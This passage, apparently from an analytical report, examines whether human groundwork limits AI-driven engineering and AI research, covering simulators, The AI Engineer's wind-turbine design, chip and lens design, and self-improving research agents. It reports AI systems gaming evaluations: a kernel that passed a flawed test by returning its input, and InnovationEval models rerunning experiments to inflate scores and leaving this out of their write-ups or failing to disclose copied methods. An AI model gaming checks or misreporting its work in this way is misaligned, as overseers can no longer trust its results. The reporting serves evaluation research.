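| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
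| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

The advice helped every model. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, at 67%, and almost matched the experts. The two weakest models gained less than 20%, perhaps because they could not carry out the ideas as well. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts' code without any advice, yet the advice still made its kernels 24% faster. So human knowledge can still help a model that already outperforms the people who supplied it.

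A lack of expert advice was not holding the system back, however. GPT-6 Astra did better alone than GPT-5.6 Sol did with expert help, so moving to a newer model helped more than the advice did. All the models also had plenty of fast feedback. Expert advice might help much more when a model can run only five tests, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

### Simulators

A simulator shortens τ by replacing a real test with a calculation. Density functional theory does this for molecules, and engineers use simulators to design things such as aircraft wings and floating wind turbines. Writing a simulator takes a lot of human knowledge, but a good one can then test many designs.

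Simulators fail where the theory is incomplete or the calculation is itself slow. They also become less trustworthy when an AI system searches hard for a high score, because the search tends to find designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found a simple example in software tests. One KernelBench task is to replace negative numbers with zero, but the standard test used no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and the test rated it as correct and 374 times faster than PyTorch. Testing a few negative inputs reveals that problem immediately, but when a simulator gets the airflow around a new kind of wing wrong, the designers may not find out until they build one.

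### Learned surrogates

A learned surrogate is a model that predicts test results from the results of earlier tests. *LoMuS*, for example, predicts protein stability using measurements by Tsuboyama and colleagues.

Even a rough surrogate can save many real tests. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works, and a surrogate keeps half of the good candidates but only 1% of the bad ones. Among those it keeps, about one in 200 works. A team would then need about 140 real tests for an even chance of finding one that works, instead of about 6,900 without the surrogate.

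Rozanov and colleagues object that a surrogate must first learn from real tests. If each test takes a week, they say, collecting thousands or millions of results is the problem the surrogate was supposed to solve. Parallel testing overcame this problem for protein stability. The objection is much stronger for a field with a few dozen results, or for designs unlike anything tested before, where the surrogate's predictions are least reliable.

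Some surrogates judge work instead of predicting a measurement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to score a model's reasoning during training, which gave more detailed feedback than a mark for the final answer. This reduced training steps by only about 10% on a set of mathematics problems. Slow checks are still needed because a system can learn to pass the tests it sees without doing the job well. For this reason, *EdgeBench* (2026) separates the fast tests that an AI system runs for itself from a slower outside evaluation.

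### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. This raises k and removes the wait for a person between rounds. Rozanov and colleagues cite work on one such laboratory, AlphaFlow, as evidence that chemistry is slow. AlphaFlow used reinforcement learning to improve multi-step reactions. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) cites a more recent example, a group of robots that make and optimise light-emitting nanocrystals. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites another, a laboratory in which GPT-5 worked on making proteins more cheaply.

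Robots cannot make a reaction finish sooner or cells grow faster, so they do little to speed up a test that is slow by nature. People also have to design and build equipment for each kind of test, since a machine that mixes liquids cannot test turbine blades. The software can be a weak point too. *GPT-Lab* (2023), an early laboratory run by a language model, completed the whole cycle from request to result, but the model made so many mistakes that a program had to check its output and prompt it again. Models have improved a great deal since then.

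### Knowledge from earlier training

Pre-training raises p before the first test. Dai and colleagues note that CUDA code makes up less than 0.01% of a typical model's training data, yet their model solved 90% of the Level 1 tasks before they trained it further. It must have used much of what it knew about programming in general. Pre-training may help in chemistry too. *La Agente Óptima* cites an October 2025 paper that found language models better than traditional methods at optimising reactions and attributed this to their pre-trained knowledge.

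This help is limited when little relevant material is public. A company's records of failed experiments, for example, are rarely on the internet. An engineer who has worked with those records for years may guess far better than any model, and slow tests make that advantage valuable until the company gives the records to a model. In a field that is new to everyone, people have no such advantage and must wait for the tests too.

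## How much human groundwork does automated engineering need?

Engineers who design ships, bridges or wind turbines usually start with existing simulators, safety codes and earlier designs, and an AI system can use all of these too. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, The AI Engineer, built by a team at Zhejiang University and its industrial partners. The team used it to design the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine, a steel platform that must hold the turbine nearly upright in storms and survive 25 years of waves.

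Good simulators for this job already exist, but each covers only part of it. Engineers spend much of their time moving data between programs, finding out why a calculation failed and starting again. The AI Engineer automates that work.

### How The AI Engineer works

The user describes in ordinary language what the owner wants, the sea conditions at the site and the safety rules that apply. A language model turns the description into a structured specification. The system then loads OC4, a published reference design for a floating platform, and marks out the region where steel may go.

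Next it looks for a good shape. A program divides the region into small blocks, each either solid or almost empty, and searches for the arrangement that minimises

C = ½ UᵀKU

for a fixed amount of material. U lists how far each point moves under load and K describes the structure's stiffness, so C is small when the structure bends little. The program removes blocks that carry little stress and adds blocks where stress is high, until C stops falling.

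The system then enlarges the shape for the bigger turbine. It keeps the heights the same and multiplies the widths by about √(new power / old power), so a platform for four times the power starts out twice as wide. Another optimiser adjusts this multiplier to save steel while keeping the platform's tilt at full thrust to 5° or less.

After that, a search over many candidates finds the diameter and wall thickness of each tube that give the lightest design meeting the safety codes. For example, no part may carry more than its allowed load, and fatigue damage at the welds may reach only a third of what they could theoretically bear. Zwind, a simulator of wind, waves and moving structures, then tests the result under normal and extreme conditions.

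When something fails, the language model reads the error and changes the plan. If a calculation doesn't settle on an answer, for instance, the system can loosen the tolerance or apply the load in smaller steps. If a tube is overloaded, the optimiser changes its dimensions. But Yu and colleagues wrote the list of possible fixes in advance, and an ordinary program might also be able to choose from it. They do not report a comparison with such a program, so it is hard to say how much the language model contributes.

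The last component, the Automated Reviewer, decides when to stop. It gives each design five marks out of 100 and combines them:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life.

The search can end once the optimiser has finished and a design meets every safety limit, scores at least 85, and has no mark below 60. The best design scored 91.

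### The result and what people supplied

That design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes needed for TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The saving for the whole foundation is 450 tonnes.

The team submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which checks the safety of ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the basic design and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and then about the moorings and extreme weather. The team responded with further analyses and revisions, so the design that the society approved in principle was not exactly the one the system first produced.

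People had supplied a great deal before the search began:

- Solvers. CalculiX calculates stresses in almost any structure. Zwind is more specialised, and members of the team had already published research using it.
- A reference design. OC4 gave the system a sensible layout and dimensions to start from.
- Safety codes. These provided the numerical limits on tilt, stress, vibration and fatigue.
- Earlier projects. The team set the reviewer's scoring using 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 megawatts.
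- Site and project information. TuQiang's owner provided the site data, and the chief engineer of its foundation provided design information.
- Set-up. Connecting the programs and calibrating the reviewer took about three person-months.

It would be misleading to compare three person-months with the 4,800 that two hundred people would put in over two years of full-time work, because the TuQiang consortium was developing a machine to be built and The AI Engineer started with the consortium's results. TuQiang's chief scientist is also one of the system's authors. A human team with the same information might also have saved some steel on a second attempt.

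### How far can the result be trusted?

Approval in principle covers only the concept. Engineers still have to do the detailed design, plan the welding and lifting, and test the platform against breaking waves, which Zwind cannot fully simulate. The system accounts for fabrication only roughly, so part of the 8.1% could disappear when engineers add what a shipyard needs.

The evidence for the Automated Reviewer is weaker than the evidence for the design. The team scored the 11 projects a second time, using published safety rules, and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. With only 11 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The team also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11, since nine would be 82% and ten would be 91%. The team had also calibrated the reviewer on these same projects,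 so the comparison could not show how well it judges an unfamiliar design.

Yu and colleagues also present the approval as proof that a score of 85 predicts certification, but one success cannot show this, because they submitted no design with a lower score. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of projects that had passed regulatory review, so most of those projects passed with lower scores. More than half of the score depends on steel use and cost, while the society's questions were about safety.

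TuQiang was both the design used for comparison and one of the 11 calibration projects. This overlap matters less for the steel saving, which comes from comparing two weights, than for the reviewer's assessment, because the reviewer's standard for good design came partly from TuQiang. The case still shows that a mostly automatic process can produce a competitive concept when the solvers, codes and earlier designs already exist.

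### General models without a prepared workflow

*EngDesign*, a benchmark presented in *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests language models without such a workflow. It has 101 engineering tasks in nine fields, including robot control, circuits and load-bearing structures. For each task, graduate students and researchers wrote a description, a marking scheme, a program to test the answer and a reference design that met every requirement. Reviewers checked the tasks, and then professors in each field checked them again. Many of the tests run a simulation, because a design problem can have any number of correct answers.

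The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of attempts. It did best in robotics, at 63%, and passed 24% in mechanical systems. None of the 12 models passed any attempt at analogue chip design, although there were only five such tasks.

Four models did much better when Guo and colleagues showed them their previous designs and test results and asked for improvements. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset. The test programs therefore helped to produce good designs as well as mark them. They didn't help with analogue chips, where the models still failed after ten rounds.

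The researchers also sorted the failures of three models by cause. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints together accounted for roughly 55% to 67% of the failures, and arithmetic errors for at most 9%. A model can learn from a simulator that it has broken a constraint, but it may not learn which piece of engineering knowledge would fix the problem.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The benchmark is more useful for showing how much groundwork people had to do. They had to write 101 separate test programs because the tasks were so varied, whereas The AI Engineer could use one set-up for thousands of versions of the same foundation.

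### Chip design and its secrets

Chip design has excellent simulators and very precise rules, but companies keep most of their designs private. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with software, where models can learn from billions of lines of public code, bug reports and tests. Chip designs are covered by confidentiality agreements and are often tied to one manufacturing process or one vendor's file format. The records that explain how engineers reached a design, such as bug reports and timing analyses, are just as hard to get.

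Programs that could grade an AI system's work are scarce for the same reasons. Some grading also relies on judgement. An engineer might decide that a small violation of a manufacturing rule is acceptable, or that the tests have covered enough unusual cases. Lee and colleagues, who work at Meta, New York University and Stanford, say that turning such decisions into automatic checks is already a substantial engineering problem.

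They also point out that chip designers already use programs that prove two versions of a circuit equivalent, check that signals arrive on time and test whether a factory can make the layout. These programs can provide the rewards for training an AI system without new human labels, and most of what they check applies to many chips. Frontier models have been getting better at writing the code that describes a circuit's logic, despite the shortage of examples.

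Secrecy is also a smaller obstacle for a company that designs chips itself. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. AI helped the team explore options, shorten the cycle of design and checking, and fit more arithmetic circuits on the chip.

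OpenAI gives no estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, accepts the fast schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also attributes the speed to heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team.

The programming of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives more direct evidence about human groundwork. A new chip has little or no public code for a model to learn from. Even so, AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code. OpenAI had made this easier by designing the chip to behave predictably, so that both people and AI could program it. People put structure into the chip, and every later program for it can benefit.

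*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, describes expert-level improvements to Jalapeño's circuits and further work with the chip maker AMD. OpenAI's models also improved designs for RISC-V processors and worked on designing one from a written specification. RISC-V is an open standard with many public designs, so these results don't show how well models would handle a confidential manufacturing process. The AMD work is closer to that case, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in how it presents all of these projects.

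Faster circuit design would still leave other work. Lee and colleagues use a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft software developers, who spent about 44% of their time on coding, testing and similar tasks. If AI made those tasks ten times faster and changed nothing else, overall productivity would rise by a factor of

1 / (0.56 + 0.44/10) ≈ 1.66.

No comparable figures exist for chip designers, and AI may also speed up some of the remaining work, such as writing specifications. Still, the calculation explains why Lee and colleagues expect planning, review and validation to become the bottlenecks.

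### Lenses and public designs

Lens designers have published much more of their work. *Prompt-to-prescription* (Maman, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) used a library of 1,674 lens designs from patents and older publications. When a user describes a lens in words, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out the focal length, aperture, sensor size and magnification. A program finds the three closest designs in the library, and the model uses them to write a starting design. An optimiser then traces rays of light through the lens and adjusts its curves and spacings to sharpen the image.

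For an ordinary 50-millimetre camera lens, the system's design focused light more tightly than the patented design it had started from. A lens for measuring mechanical parts came close to the sharpest focus that the physics of light allows. A lens for inspecting electronics did less well, and its spot was about two and a half times as large as that limit. Maman and colleagues checked the designs in standard commercial software, so all of these results are simulated.

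They also asked for a lens unlike any in the library, with a focal length of 10 millimetres and a thick glass prism behind it. The prism forces the lens to focus unusually far behind its last element. Claude found a suitable arrangement that neither the request nor the examples named, presumably from what it had learned about optics in training. But the optimiser produced a lens with a focal length of 13 millimetres, 30% longer than specified.

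Nobody had to collect new data for any of these lenses. The system's designers used a library, ray-tracing software and laws of optics that already existed, much as the developers of protein models used the Protein Data Bank.

### Why factories are harder

Groundwork is much harder to reuse in manufacturing. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several barriers. Factory data are often noisy, incomplete or inconsistently formatted. Many models are opaque, so engineers hesitate to trust them where mistakes have serious consequences. The physics of a process can be difficult to build into a model, and connecting the model to working machinery takes further work.

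Poor transfer is the barrier most relevant to whether human work limits progress. A model trained on one machine, production line or factory often performs badly on another, and the new site may have few labelled examples. If engineers must collect and label data at every site, the human work grows with the number of sites. Better general models might reduce this work, but they would still need to learn how each machine behaves.

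Researchers have also given less attention to the final stages of engineering. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 114 studies from 2014 to mid-2024 on mechanical products and found little work on validating a finished product and too little testing under real conditions. The review mostly predates systems like The AI Engineer, but that project also stopped before the prototype stage.

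### What can be reused?

Yu and colleagues say their approach can move to other fields that have reliable solvers, written standards and a set of existing designs, and they give long-span bridges as an example. The table shows how their account applies to a bridge and to a second floating foundation.

| Groundwork | Another floating foundation | A long-span bridge |
|---|---|---|
| General stress solver | Reuse | Reuse |
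| Wind and wave simulator | Reuse | Replace with bridge software |
| Limits from safety codes | Mostly reuse | Replace with bridge codes |
| Starting design | Reuse if the shape is similar | Replace |
| Reviewer's scoring | Reuse, but update as designs improve | Rebuild from existing bridges |
| Fixes for failed calculations | Reuse | Mostly reuse |
| Site conditions | Collect again | Collect again |
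| Detailed design and physical tests | Repeat | Repeat |

For a bridge, most of the replacements already exist and mainly need to be connected. Yu and colleagues expect a field with digital tools and written standards to need about three person-months of work or less, though they have not tried a second field. Engineers can then reuse that work for every design the system produces.

In a field without reliable solvers, someone must first work out the physics or run enough experiments to do without it, and that can take years. Yu and colleagues accept that their system would not currently help in such a field.

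The work listed in the last two rows of the table limits the savings even where the groundwork is complete. A second foundation in different water needs new site data, and people must still finish the design and test it. With automation, producing the concept takes much less labour, but the total labour for each new foundation is still well above zero.

### Can language models do the set-up?

Much of the set-up for The AI Engineer was connecting programs, reading safety codes and compiling figures from earlier projects. Language models are now good at writing code and extracting numbers from documents, so they could probably do a large part of this work, though Yu and colleagues did not test this. A simple experiment would be to give a model the manuals, codes and published designs for a new field, then measure how many hours of human help it needed to produce a working system.

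People would still have to check the result carefully. If a model copied a load limit wrongly, the optimiser would use the wrong limit, and every design could look safe when none was. An independent review like the China Classification Society's might catch the mistake, but only after the search had finished.

A model also has to notice when it lacks a fact. One user of the lens system said the light would come from a narrow-band LED but did not give its colour. Claude assumed a wavelength of 550 nanometres, which is green. If the LED were red, the optimiser would sharpen the lens for the wrong light. A model can avoid this mistake by asking the user.

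Some knowledge is harder to obtain because nobody has written it down. According to Lee and colleagues, for example, workarounds for power problems in particular chip manufacturing processes often exist only in engineers' heads. New engineers used to pick up some of this knowledge from colleagues during reviews and debugging, but an AI system can use it only if someone records it. Once the last engineer who knew the reasons for a workaround has left, even a better model cannot recover them. It could still rediscover some workarounds through simulation and testing, but it would be repeating work that people had already done.

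## Can AI systems find the structure themselves?

A field can need structure without needing people to supply it. The kernel-writing system AdaExplore, for example, collected its 78 programming rules from its own errors. How far this can go depends on what people leave for the system to decide:

- Tuning. People define a set of options, such as learning rates and layer sizes, and the system looks for the best combination.
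- Invention. People choose a problem and a way to score answers, and the system looks for a new method.
- Problem choice. The system also decides what to work on and how to measure success.

Discussions of "self-improving" AI often use the same few terms for fundamentally different ambitions, from revising an answer to running AI research. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found this in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers.

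### Architecture search and AutoML-Zero

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout. In a well-known version from 2016, Google researchers had one network propose layouts for another. They trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as the proposer's reward. They tried 12,800 layouts, using 800 graphics chips.

Every layout came from a set of options that people had designed, and that set seems to explain much of the layouts' success. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing layouts at random from such a set did about as well as leading search methods.

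In 2020 another Google team replaced the menu with a tiny programming language. Their system, AutoML-Zero, searched for whole learning programs, each with one part that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from examples. It built these parts from a set of about 65 basic operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. It kept a population of programs, repeatedly copied a good one with a random change, and discarded the oldest. Starting from empty programs, it rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, although nobody had built gradients into it.

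In this case a machine did find structure, but the structure was very general and had been known for decades. Random changes usually break a program, so the search needed huge numbers of candidates and tasks small enough to score almost instantly. A later program search at Google found something new, a rule called Lion that updates a network's parameters using less memory than the usual rule.

### Language models propose the changes

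Newer systems ask a language model for changes instead of making them at random, so a much larger share of the candidates is worth testing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
2. The system takes some earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them in a prompt.
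3. A Gemini language model proposes an edit.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices the ordinary way takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. People had already put the problem in a form that lets a computer check any proposed method exactly.

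AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. So the system sped up the training of its own successors, but only slightly.

ASI-Arch, presented by a Chinese team in July 2025, applies a similar loop to language-model architecture. One agent proposes a design, another writes and repairs the code, and a third analyses the results. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours, it had found 106 designs that beat human-made ones on the team's tests. All 106 belong to one family, linear attention, which people had developed as a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation. The tests also used small models, so they don't show whether the gains would hold in large ones.

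### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits one file of code that trains a small language model. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if the model gets better at predicting text. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applying them all to a somewhat larger model made its training 11% faster.

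Karpathy had already spent months tuning this code by hand. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that interact in ways that are hard for a person to notice. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists, though he expects less progress in areas that are harder to measure.

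Some critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, the family of automatic tuning methods that includes architecture search. He called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up. The agent is free to do all of this, but *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which its edits behaved like ordinary tuning and did worse than two classical tuning programs.

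An AI system did better in a more open contest, Parameter Golf, a public competition to train very small language models. Aiden, a research agent from the company Weco, set seven official records in about 22 days, according to AI Engineer (2026), and other people reviewed and reproduced its entries. Aiden also read the other competitors' attempts, so its records drew partly on human ideas.

### AIDE² rewrites the researcher

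Weco's AIDE² goes further by letting a research agent's own code change. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The system grades each rewritten agent by

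g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where T is the number of tasks and r is the score of the agent's final solution on private data that it never sees. Every agent gets the same budget in dollars, so it can't raise its grade by spending more. The rewrite replaces the current agent only if g goes up.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human, an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat AIDE_human on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

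One of its main improvements was a better way to divide its effort. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The new one chooses among five broad strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, mostly with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the largest value of

average score + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where n is the number of steps so far and n_j is the number that used strategy j. After 100 steps, a strategy used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and one used five times gets 1.36, so the agent keeps returning to neglected approaches. The agent also replaced its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments.

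Peter Auer and two colleagues published UCB1 in 2002, so the system found a good use for an existing human idea rather than inventing a new one. Some of its additions had no effect. For example, a rule for ignoring lucky scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

The weather forecasting result is closer to finding domain structure. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model, a kind of problem the selection tasks didn't include. The final agent and an earlier improved version both arrived at the same family of changes to the model's numerical method in all three attempts. The original agent and AIDE_human each found something comparable at most once.

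Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a better research agent is better at improving research agents. They ran the outer loop three times with an agent from halfway through the original run and three times with AIDE_human. The average final grade was 0.780 with the halfway agent and 0.782 with AIDE_human, and they call the test inconclusive. AIDE² has therefore shown repeated improvement but no acceleration.

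In all of these systems, people decided in advance what counted as better.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Layer sizes and connections | The menu, the training method and the task |
| AutoML-Zero | The whole learning program | The basic operations, the three-part format and the tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | The starting program and the scoring function |
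| ASI-Arch | The design of a small language model | The family of designs, the training data and the tests |
| Autoresearch | One file of training code | The data, the score and the time limit |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The tasks, the budgets, the language models and the rule for accepting a rewrite |

People still decide at least as many things as before, but their decisions are less specific to each problem. Weco's staff did not have to tell AIDE² anything about weather beyond the task itself.

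### Do agents change how models learn?

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to separate invention from tuning. It contains ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one graphics chip to improve the algorithm, guided by a quick approximate score. A separate program then runs the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on a measure the agent cannot use.

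A score of 0.1 means that the new algorithm matches the original, and 1 is the highest possible score. Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166, and Opus 5 did best with 0.250. More than 40% of the attempts scored below 0.1, meaning they made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model.

The scale makes the successes look smaller than they are. One task is to remove parameters from a language model while keeping its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, as low as possible. The original method gives 53.4, and the best attempts reached 13.0. Using natural logarithms, as the benchmark does, their score is

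0.1 + 0.9 × (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / ln 53.4 ≈ 0.42.

A score of 1 would require a model that predicts every word with certainty. The model's perplexity is about 11 before any removal, so a method that did no damage would score only about 0.46.

The changes the agents tried are more informative than their scores. Of 263 submissions that changed something classifiable, 141 left the learning method alone and adjusted things like training time, the learning rate or the choice of saved model. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other submissions. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the difference doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns also rose with reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting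 to 64% at the highest.

Few submissions supplied the kind of structure that people usually provide, but several of the best did. In one task, a language model learns to solve board puzzles by trial and error, and the original algorithm solves 17% of them. Some agents generated many boards, labelled each step with its best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. The model then solved every test puzzle. In another task, the agent had to find the best way to average 72 models. It first rebuilt the test so that each trial took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. This shortened its own feedback time, which is one of the jobs that Rozanov and colleagues assign to human experts.

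### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the most direct test of invention in AI research. A model has to come up with a technique as good as one from a human paper it has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

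Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Neither found anything comparable to SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its gain fell outside the task's rules. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gains within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

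Both models inflated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments. Training results vary by chance, so if a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above its true level. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would raise their scores in this way. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both models also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the work they had built on.

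Problems of this kind are common in AI-written research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that the researchers examined 135 such papers and that none met all the criteria scientists had set. If a person has to repeat the experiments before trusting a result, automation saves much less time.

While Owen and Bye were finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 was given the full text of the paper. None of them matched the original result even with a known idea to work from, so a shortage of ideas can't be the only problem.

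InnovationEval has tested only one innovation so far. If a model could match one human innovation in ten, a test with a single innovation would miss this ability nine times out of ten. The innovation tested, SDPO, is also a method that worked. Other researchers presumably spent similar budgets on ideas that failed and went unpublished, so the models were held to a harder standard than the average human project. The field also moves quickly, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

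*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. For example, they persisted with dead ends and misjudged what would be worth publishing.

### Why has mathematics gone better?

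On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

Some of the year's results were new constructions, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the help of Fable. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials has a non-zero constant for a quantity called its Jacobian determinant, then another set of polynomials can undo the function. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely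 quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Other results were proofs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

Some of the work began with very little human guidance. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation METR, quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, so any structure Claude needed beyond existing mathematics did not come from that person.

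Quick and reliable checking is the obvious explanation for the contrast. A proof checker such as Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and running it 20 times won't change the result. A model can therefore learn from millions of attempts during training, and people can later trust a checked proof without trusting the model's account of it. In InnovationEval, each experiment used expensive computing time and gave a noisy result, and the models could exploit the noise.

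AI research itself offers some support for this explanation. Anthropic set its agents a problem with a clear score, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's labels. The score is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23, and the agents did better.

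However, automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the Xena Project found that only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The other papers still needed human readers, and according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Autoresearch has a fast automatic score but mostly leads to small adjustments.

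Several other differences may matter:

- Reasoning is enough. A mathematician, or a model, can often discover that an idea fails by thinking it through. Nobody can work out by thought alone how a new training method will affect a large network.
- A proof settles the question. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, points out that researchers value a new learning method for how it will do on problems they have not tried yet. He blames the lack of an agreed way to judge this for the continued use of variants of PPO, a training algorithm from around 2016.
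- The models differ. OpenAI's mathematics came from a model it has not released, while the main InnovationEval results came from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The count differs. Progress on 372 of 4,000 problems is a success rate of about 9%. A model with the same rate in AI research would probably have failed a test with one problem.

The last difference may be the most important. OpenAI's model failed on roughly nine in ten problems, but people remember the successes, and each attempt took so little compute that it was possible to collect hundreds of them. If each idea took 3,000 GPU-hours to try, a lab would need 12 million GPU-hours to try 4,000 ideas.

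### Who chooses the problem and the score?

METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the human expertise used to choose the problem, train the model or check the answer. In mathematics, much of this work is reusable. One proof checker works for every field of mathematics, and mathematicians had published long lists of open problems before any model could solve them. AlphaEvolve needs more from people, because someone has to write a scoring function for each new kind of problem.

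A self-improving agent scored on a fixed test also stalls once it has learned everything the test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The university's researchers have developed a method meant to keep such agents improving beyond that point. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes the related argument that returns diminish while the set of changes an agent can make stays the same, and that rewriting the agent's tools and tests might enlarge that set even if the underlying model doesn't change. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

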